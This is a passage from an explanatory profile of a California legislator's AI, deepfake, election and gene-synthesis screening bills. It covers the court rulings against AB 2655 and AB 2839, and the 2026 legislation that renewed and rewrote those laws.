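Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan. On July 26, 2024, he posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as a parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Musk reposted it on X, and Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). Kohls sued over both laws minutes after Newsom signed them, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

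X Corp., the video platform Rumble, the satirical website The Babylon Bee, and the lawyer and blogger Kelly Chang Rickert later also sued. Alliance Defending Freedom, a conservative legal group representing the last three, said in *Rumble v. Bonta* (2025) that the legislature had fast-tracked both bills in response to Newsom's remark. Both bills were before the Senate Judiciary Committee more than three weeks before Kohls posted his video, so the remark could not have prompted them. It may have affected the final text of AB 2839, however. Kohls's lawyers say legislators worked with Newsom's office when they replaced the satire exemption with a labeling requirement.

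All the cases went to John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento. On October 2, 2024, about a month before the presidential election, he temporarily blocked AB 2839, and the state did not appeal.

### The Section 230 ruling on AB 2655

Mendez ruled on AB 2655 from the bench on August 5, 2025. The question was whether Section 230 preempted the law, meaning that the state law had to give way because it conflicted with federal law. Section 230 preempts a state-law claim if the claim is against an online service, concerns information that someone else supplied, and treats the service as the publisher of that information. The two sides disagreed only about whether AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers.

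Mendez held that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230. Deciding whether to take down someone else's post is a publisher's job, he reasoned, so a law that makes a platform liable for leaving a post up treats it as a publisher. He compared adding a label to editing. The reporting duty depended on the removal and labelling duties, so it was invalid too. It also conflicted with another part of Section 230, which protects services that give users tools to restrict objectionable material, because AB 2655 let officials sue a platform if its tool did not satisfy them. "No parts of AB 2655 can be salvaged," he said, as quoted in the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

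The state had also argued that the First Amendment does not protect the lies AB 2655 covered, because they cause specific and tangible harm, but Mendez did not decide that question. A spokesperson for Newsom said his office was reviewing the decision and still considered "commonsense labeling requirements" important for elections, The Washington Stand reported.

The ruling ended almost all enforcement of AB 2655. The formal judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), protects only X Corp. and Rumble, but the state then agreed not to enforce the law against any service that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. That agreement, recorded in the same court's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), will end if an appeals court overturns the judgment.

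California appealed on September 19, 2025, to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. X Corp.'s brief quotes the state's main arguments. The state argued that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers because it gives them no editorial discretion and they must remove or label any fake that meets its definition, whatever they think of it. The state also said that platforms need not actively monitor posts and would be penalized for breaking a law, not for making a publishing decision.

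The argument about discretion is hard to reconcile with Section 230. A newspaper that must print or withdraw an article on the government's orders has lost control over its publishing, but the order still concerns publishing. Platforms would also have had to judge whether a video was satire or likely to harm a candidate. The argument about breaking a law could apply to any statute, and the Ninth Circuit has already used Section 230 to block claims based on statutes. The monitoring argument is stronger because most of the duties began with a user's report, but X Corp. pointed to the requirement that platforms identify copies of fakes they had already removed.

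The appeal was pending in March 2026, when Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X Corp., counted eleven outside briefs supporting the challengers. Even if California wins on Section 230, the First Amendment claims will remain.

### The free speech ruling on AB 2839

Mendez decided the free speech case against Pellerin's law on August 29, 2025, in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). The state compared the law to fraud and defamation laws and said it applied only to fakes that passed for records of real events. The state's expert testified that false impressions from deepfakes last and spread too quickly for governments to counter.

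Mendez agreed that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them, but he objected to AB 2839's method. The law punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. It let almost anyone sue and did not require proof that a fake had harmed anyone. He also found its standards too vague, because the same fake might drive some voters away from a candidate and attract others. The state's lawyer would not take a position when he asked whether the law covered the Harris video.

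Mendez also ruled against the requirement to label satire. He wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and on many of the challengers' videos the required words would have filled the whole screen.

He suggested narrower approaches, such as banning only false statements about when and how to vote, or allowing only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue. He also faulted the state for not showing that fact-checking would fail. On this point he relied on the challengers' expert, who cited the chatbot Grok and Community Notes, the system X's users use to add corrections to posts. This is the least convincing part of the ruling, because a correction does little for people who have already seen a fake and do not return to the post before voting.

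The decision does not apply to AB 730, the 2019 law that Berman later sought to extend. AB 730 lets only the candidate sue and exempts satire without requiring a label, so it avoids two of the faults Mendez found. But it also singles out speech about candidates, so a court would probably apply the same demanding test to it.

The injunction against AB 2839 protects only Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. The law has not been repealed, but anyone trying to use it would have to overcome a ruling that it is unconstitutional on its face. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's account of the case, which runs to March 2026, describes Ninth Circuit briefs only on AB 2655 and mentions no separate appeal over AB 2839.

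### Child abuse material and AI literacy

Berman's other main AI bill of 2024, AB 1831, dealt with sexual images of children. Existing California law applied only to images of real children, and prosecutors had to prove that the child was real. A person could possess or share a realistic AI-generated image without committing the state offence, and as the tools improved, it became harder to prove that a picture was real.

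Berman wrote AB 1831 with the California District Attorneys Association. The bill made it a crime to create, possess or distribute AI-generated child sexual abuse material, as he explained in his newsletter *Leading on Common Sense AI Safety* (2025). AB 602, his 2019 law on sexual deepfakes, had given victims only a right to sue, which is of little use when an image shows a child who does not exist. AB 1831 also avoids the main weakness of AB 2655, because prosecutors can charge the person who made or kept the material without holding a platform responsible for a user's post.

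AB 2876, also from 2024, directs the state commission that advises on the school curriculum to consider adding AI literacy to the guidelines for mathematics, science and history–social science when it next revises them. The law defines AI literacy as knowing how AI works and how to use it, including its limitations and ethical implications. It does not require a separate course or oblige the commission to adopt any particular lesson.

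### The proposed federal moratorium

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Berman attacked the moratorium in his newsletter while Congress was still debating the bill. He argued that California had acted because Congress had not, and that the moratorium would invalidate the protections the state had already passed, such as AB 730, AB 2655 and AB 1831. He also noted that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, admitted she had not known the moratorium was in it.

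Berman said he wanted to encourage constructive uses of AI while limiting abuses, and wrote that "as technology advances, so too must our laws". He again called AB 730 the first law of its kind, although Texas had acted earlier. He also overstated the threat to AB 1831, which would probably have survived because the House text exempted provisions that carried criminal penalties.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium, and Trump signed the bill without it. Five weeks later, Mendez struck down AB 2655 under Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996.

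## Gene synthesis screening and the renewal of the deepfake law in 2026

In February 2026 Berman introduced AB 1864, a bill covering companies that sell synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. The bill addresses the risk that someone will use made-to-order genetic material to build a biological weapon, whereas his earlier AI bills had mostly dealt with fake or abusive media. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, as part of a package of AI and biotechnology bills announced in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

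### Gene synthesis and the argument about AI

DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, long chains of chemical units called nucleotides, whose order carries biological instructions. In gene synthesis, a company or laboratory builds such a chain chemically from a written sequence instead of copying it from a living organism. Researchers usually order the chains online from specialist companies, but some laboratories now make them in-house with benchtop machines. Medical and agricultural researchers use the technique routinely.

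Gene synthesis can be dangerous because some sequences belong to viruses, bacteria and toxins that governments strictly control. Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two advocacy groups that co-sponsored AB 1864, pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried in the 1990s to obtain Ebola and produce botulinum toxin. They said the cult failed partly because it had to collect samples from nature, an obstacle that gene synthesis removes. They also cited an illegal laboratory that officials found in Reedley, California, in 2023, where operators stored HIV, malaria and the virus that causes COVID-19. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), a staff analysis for the floor vote, summarises both examples. The Reedley case shows that reckless operators exist, but the sponsors did not say that the laboratory had used synthetic DNA.

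In his statement to the committees, Berman said innovation "cannot come at the expense of protecting public health" and called the bill a commonsense way to require practices that the federal government already recognised. He did not mention AI, but his supporters argued that it could give a novice some of the skill needed to turn the right DNA into a working pathogen.

The California Senate Health Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) cites a 2025 preprint in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory procedures. This is evidence that a model can give expert advice, though following it in a laboratory also takes practical skill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported AB 1864. It wrote that the advances that will help cure disease also make dangerous biology easier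 to design, so developers should build safeguards into models and pair them with protections such as screening. The bill places duties on DNA sellers but not on AI developers.

The case for screening does not depend on how much AI helps, because a seller who checks an order will catch the same dangerous sequence whether the buyer got the idea from a chatbot or a textbook.

### The gaps in voluntary screening

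Many companies already screened their orders. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, has a common screening protocol, and its members have about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity. But a 2025 survey of more than 700 providers and manufacturers found only 69 that confirmed they screened. Both figures can be right if the large companies screen and many small ones do not, or do not answer surveys.

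A test by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a research network, had more troubling results. Its researchers ordered sequences of concern for customers of varying legitimacy, and some orders reached fraudulent companies or home addresses even when the supplier belonged to the industry group or said it screened orders.

Weak software does not seem to be the main obstacle. Senate Health Committee staff cited a comparison of six screening tools on a federal test set, in which every tool detected more than 95 percent of the sequences it should have flagged.

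### What sellers must do

AB 1864 takes a set of federal guidelines, the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, as revised in September 2024, and makes it binding in California. Where the framework tells companies what they "should" do, the California law turns the advice into a requirement. Where companies are only "encouraged" to do something, it remains optional. The rules cover anyone who makes synthetic nucleic acids or benchtop machines in California, or who sells or delivers them to a customer there. Under the framework, these companies must:

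- declare that they comply with it;
- check orders for sequences of concern, which for now are mainly those that best match a pathogen or toxin on federal control lists;
- verify that the customer is legitimate if an order contains such a sequence, and do the same for everyone who orders a benchtop machine;
- report orders that may be illegitimate;
- keep records of orders;
- protect their systems and data against intrusion.

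Suppose a biotechnology start-up in San Diego orders a strand of 300 nucleotides from a company in Massachusetts. The company compares the strand with its database. If nothing matches, it can ship the order. If part of the strand best matches a controlled virus, the company must find out whether the buyer belongs to a genuine life-science institution and has a legitimate need for the strand. If the order then looks illegitimate, the company must report it. The start-up has no duties under the law, which exempts customers and their research unless they also sell DNA or machines.

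The final text, Chapter 852 of the 2026 statutes, differs in several ways from the version that Senate committees analysed in June. It raises the maximum penalty from $1,000 to $5,000 for each day a violation continues. It also requires companies to post their declarations of compliance on a public website, whereas the framework lets them give the declaration only to federally funded customers and agencies that ask for it. GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) reproduces the enacted wording.

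AB 1864 sets no start date, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027, under California's usual rule. The framework was due to tighten on October 13, 2026, but the law delays those changes in California until October 13, 2027. Until then, sellers need to screen only strands of 200 nucleotides or more. After that date, the threshold falls to 50, and sellers must also check whether one customer's separate short orders could fit together into a dangerous sequence. The definition of a sequence of concern will also expand to include sequences known to make an organism harmful, even if the government does not control the organism they come from.

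Only the attorney general can sue. A company that broke the law for a whole year could be fined at most about $1.8 million. The state Department of Justice estimated in the spring, before the maximum fine went up, that enforcement would cost $2.3 million a year once under way, including $1 million for outside experts.

In the California Assembly Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), staff warned that the framework is sometimes unclear about which procedures a company should adopt, which could make the law hard to enforce. They suggested that Berman consider more precise language, but the final law still relies on the framework's wording, which the experts will have to interpret. The law also still begins with a company's own declaration, which the ordering test had shown to be poor evidence of good screening, but the attorney general can now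 take a company to court if its declaration is untrue.

### Opposition and the choice of the 2024 framework

Biocom California, a life-science trade group, was the only registered opponent, and it opposed the bill unless Berman amended it. The first version allowed the state's Department of Public Health to replace the 2024 framework with later federal standards that protected Californians at least as well. Biocom said the department lacked the expertise and that biosecurity was a job for the federal government. It also objected to the 50-nucleotide threshold, the checks across multiple orders and built-in screening in benchtop machines, which it said would be costly and have uncertain benefits.

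In May Berman amended the bill to remove the department's role and use only the September 2024 text, regardless of later federal action. No group opposed the amended bill. Biocom's technical objections still applied to much of the framework, though the later delay to October 2027 gave companies more time to prepare.

The change also protected the bill from uncertainty in Washington. The framework grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they had produced nothing by June 2026. The Assembly's analysts thought it unclear whether the framework was still in force and noted that Pennsylvania State University's website described it as paused, while the Senate Health Committee's staff regarded it as the government's most recent guidance. Because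 Berman copied one dated version into state law, California's requirements do not depend on the framework's federal status. The drawback is that the legislature must pass another bill whenever the science or the federal standard changes.

Newsom had vetoed a similar bill, AB 70, in 2021. He objected to how it would fund a new state programme and asked whether a "patchwork of state and federal regulations" was the best answer to an international problem. AB 1864 created no such programme. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), staff also thought the bill would survive a challenge under the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate trade, because it treats companies inside and outside California alike. The Assembly approved the final version 77–0 on August 20 after a 47-second discussion, according to CalMatters'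 *AB 1864* (2026).

On November 5, 2026, five weeks after Newsom signed AB 1864, the federal government issued a screening policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, as 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*. Officials will phase it in over 340 days, with the last stage falling within a few days of California's October 2027 deadline. A company that sells to a federally funded laboratory in California will have to satisfy both sets of rules, which overlap at least in part, since both use a threshold of 50.

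Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, welcomed the federal policy but noted that it covers only federally funded researchers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close that gap. AB 1864 closes it in California by requiring sellers there to screen everyone's orders. It could also have some effect elsewhere. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules on market access may lead foreign companies to adopt screening for economic reasons, and the same logic applies to any supplier that wants Californian customers.

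Other criticisms of the federal policy also apply to Berman's law. Esvelt noted that a buyer can spread orders among several suppliers. Under California's rule on multiple orders, each seller looks at its own customers' purchases, so the rule would not solve that problem. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, worried that the federal rules cover only new benchtop machines and leave those already in laboratories open to misuse. AB 1864 also does little about existing machines, because it regulates making, selling and delivering them.

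### Renewing the 2019 deepfake law

AB 730, Berman's 2019 law on deceptive media about candidates, was due to expire on January 1, 2027. He extended it through another gut and amend. AB 686, originally a bill on a different subject, had gone through the Business and Professions Committee and passed the Assembly 76–0 in 2025, then stalled in the Senate. On June 9, 2026, the Senate replaced its contents with the extension. Newsom signed the bill on September 19.

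The new sunset date is January 1, 2031. LegiScan's *Assembly Bill No. 686* (2026) shows no change to what the law prohibits, who can sue or what a label must say. If the law lapses then, the older rule on doctored campaign photographs will take effect again.

The Senate passed AB 686 by 30–6 and the Assembly passed it by 63–14, according to LegiScan's *CA AB686* (2026). In 2019, four Assembly members had voted against the original bill. No organisation registered support or opposition this time, and the two members who voted no in the Assembly Elections Committee gave no reasons at the hearing.

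Berman argued that AI had made deepfakes easier to create than ever and that people were increasingly using them to mislead voters. He said the law would continue to "dissuade" people from making and spreading them, but with no known lawsuits, there is little evidence of how well it does so. At the committee hearing on August 28, transcribed by CalMatters, he called the law "the floor" and said more was needed. He acknowledged that the courts had blocked his own attempt to go further, a reference to AB 2655, and asked Congress to act because states face limits in this field. This is consistent with his opposition to the federal moratorium a year earlier, since he wanted states to be free to act until Congress did.

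The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff saw no reason to think that the court rulings of 2025 put the 2019 law at risk. They said the legal position had not changed since the 2022 extension, and that the free speech ruling against Gail Pellerin's AB 2839 could cause concern only for laws that went further than Berman's.

That was too confident, because Judge Mendez found AB 2839 unconstitutional on its face. Anyone challenging the 2019 law could argue, as he did, that the state had not shown that fact-checking would fail.

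The 2019 law is easier to defend than AB 2839. It exempts satire without requiring a label, and it also covers fakes meant to trick people into voting for a candidate, which partly answers Mendez's objection that AB 2839 punished only harmful fakes. But only the candidate shown can sue, and few will sue over a fake that flatters them.

### Repairing AB 2839

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 502, Pellerin's attempt to rewrite AB 2839 so that it could survive in court. Berman co-authored the bill. In July 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described an earlier version as narrowing the 2024 law, and the legislature narrowed the bill further after Mendez's ruling. The table compares the result with the 2019 law, using the text published by CalMatters (2026).

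| | 2019 law, extended by AB 686 | AB 2839 as passed in 2024 | AB 2839 after AB 502 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period before an election | 60 days | 120 days | 30 days |
| Period after an election | None | Up to 60 days for some content | 38 days for fakes of elections officials or voting equipment |
| Effect of the fake | Gives a fundamentally different impression from the original | Likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result | Material to voters' decisions or to confidence in the election |
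| Who can sue | The candidate shown | Any recipient, among others | The person shown, candidates, campaign committees and elections officials |
| Satire | Exempt | Exempt only with a label | Exempt if a reasonable person would recognise it, or with a label |

Several of these changes respond directly to Mendez. The new test can cover fakes that help a candidate as well as harmful ones, and obvious satire no longer needs a label. Video labels must now take up at least 4 percent of the screen's height or width, whichever is less, instead of matching the largest text on screen.

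The revision only partly fixes the law. Pellerin told the committee that only people depicted in a fake could sue, but the enacted text also lets other candidates, campaign committees and elections officials do so. Judges will still have to decide what would be "material" to a voter. That is not much easier than predicting whether a fake would hurt a candidate's chances, the kind of judgement that Mendez found too vague.

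The shorter period also makes Berman's extension more useful. If an opponent posts a doctored video of an Assembly candidate 45 days before an election, AB 2839 no longer applies, so the candidate has to rely on the 2019 law. In the last 30 days, she may be able to use either law.

AB 502 passed the Senate 30–9 and the Assembly 61–17, according to LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2026). Legislators made it an urgency measure, so it took effect immediately, in time for the November election.

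### Election security and paid influencers

The election package that the Governor of California announced on September 19, in *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026), included two more of Berman's bills. AB 1130 adds penalties for people who fail to disclose that a campaign paid them to post political content online. Like the label in the 2019 law, the disclosure is meant to tell viewers what they are looking at without removing the content.

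AB 2281 concerns the Office of Elections Cybersecurity, which Berman's 2018 law created. In 2025 the Trump administration reduced federal help that state and county election officials had relied on. It ended funding for a centre that shared warnings about threats to elections, and cut $10 million, nearly half the budget, from a related centre for state and local governments. In 2024 the elections centre had passed on information about bomb threats and suspicious mailings in 15 states, including California, according to the California Assembly Elections Committee's *Office of Elections Cybersecurity* (2026).

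AB 2281 requires the state office to assess whether California needs to replace what it lost, and lets it consult academic researchers on how to protect elections. The bill provides no replacement money, and Senate staff expected it to cost the state almost nothing. It passed the Senate 30–10 and the Assembly 60–11, according to CalMatters' *AB 2281* (2026). Any improvement in security will depend on what the office recommends and whether the legislature funds it.

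### The last term

AI remained a small part of Berman's work in 2026. Assemblymember Berman's *2026 Bills* (2026) lists 16 measures, on subjects such as payday loans, diaper ingredients and suicide prevention training. Only AB 1864 is closely connected to AI. Berman also sat on the Assembly Elections Committee, which he had once chaired and which Pellerin now led.

California's term limits allow Berman 12 years in the legislature, counting both houses. He took office in December 2016, so the two-year term up for election in November 2026 was the last he could seek. He would have to leave in December 2028, two years before his deepfake law next comes up for renewal.
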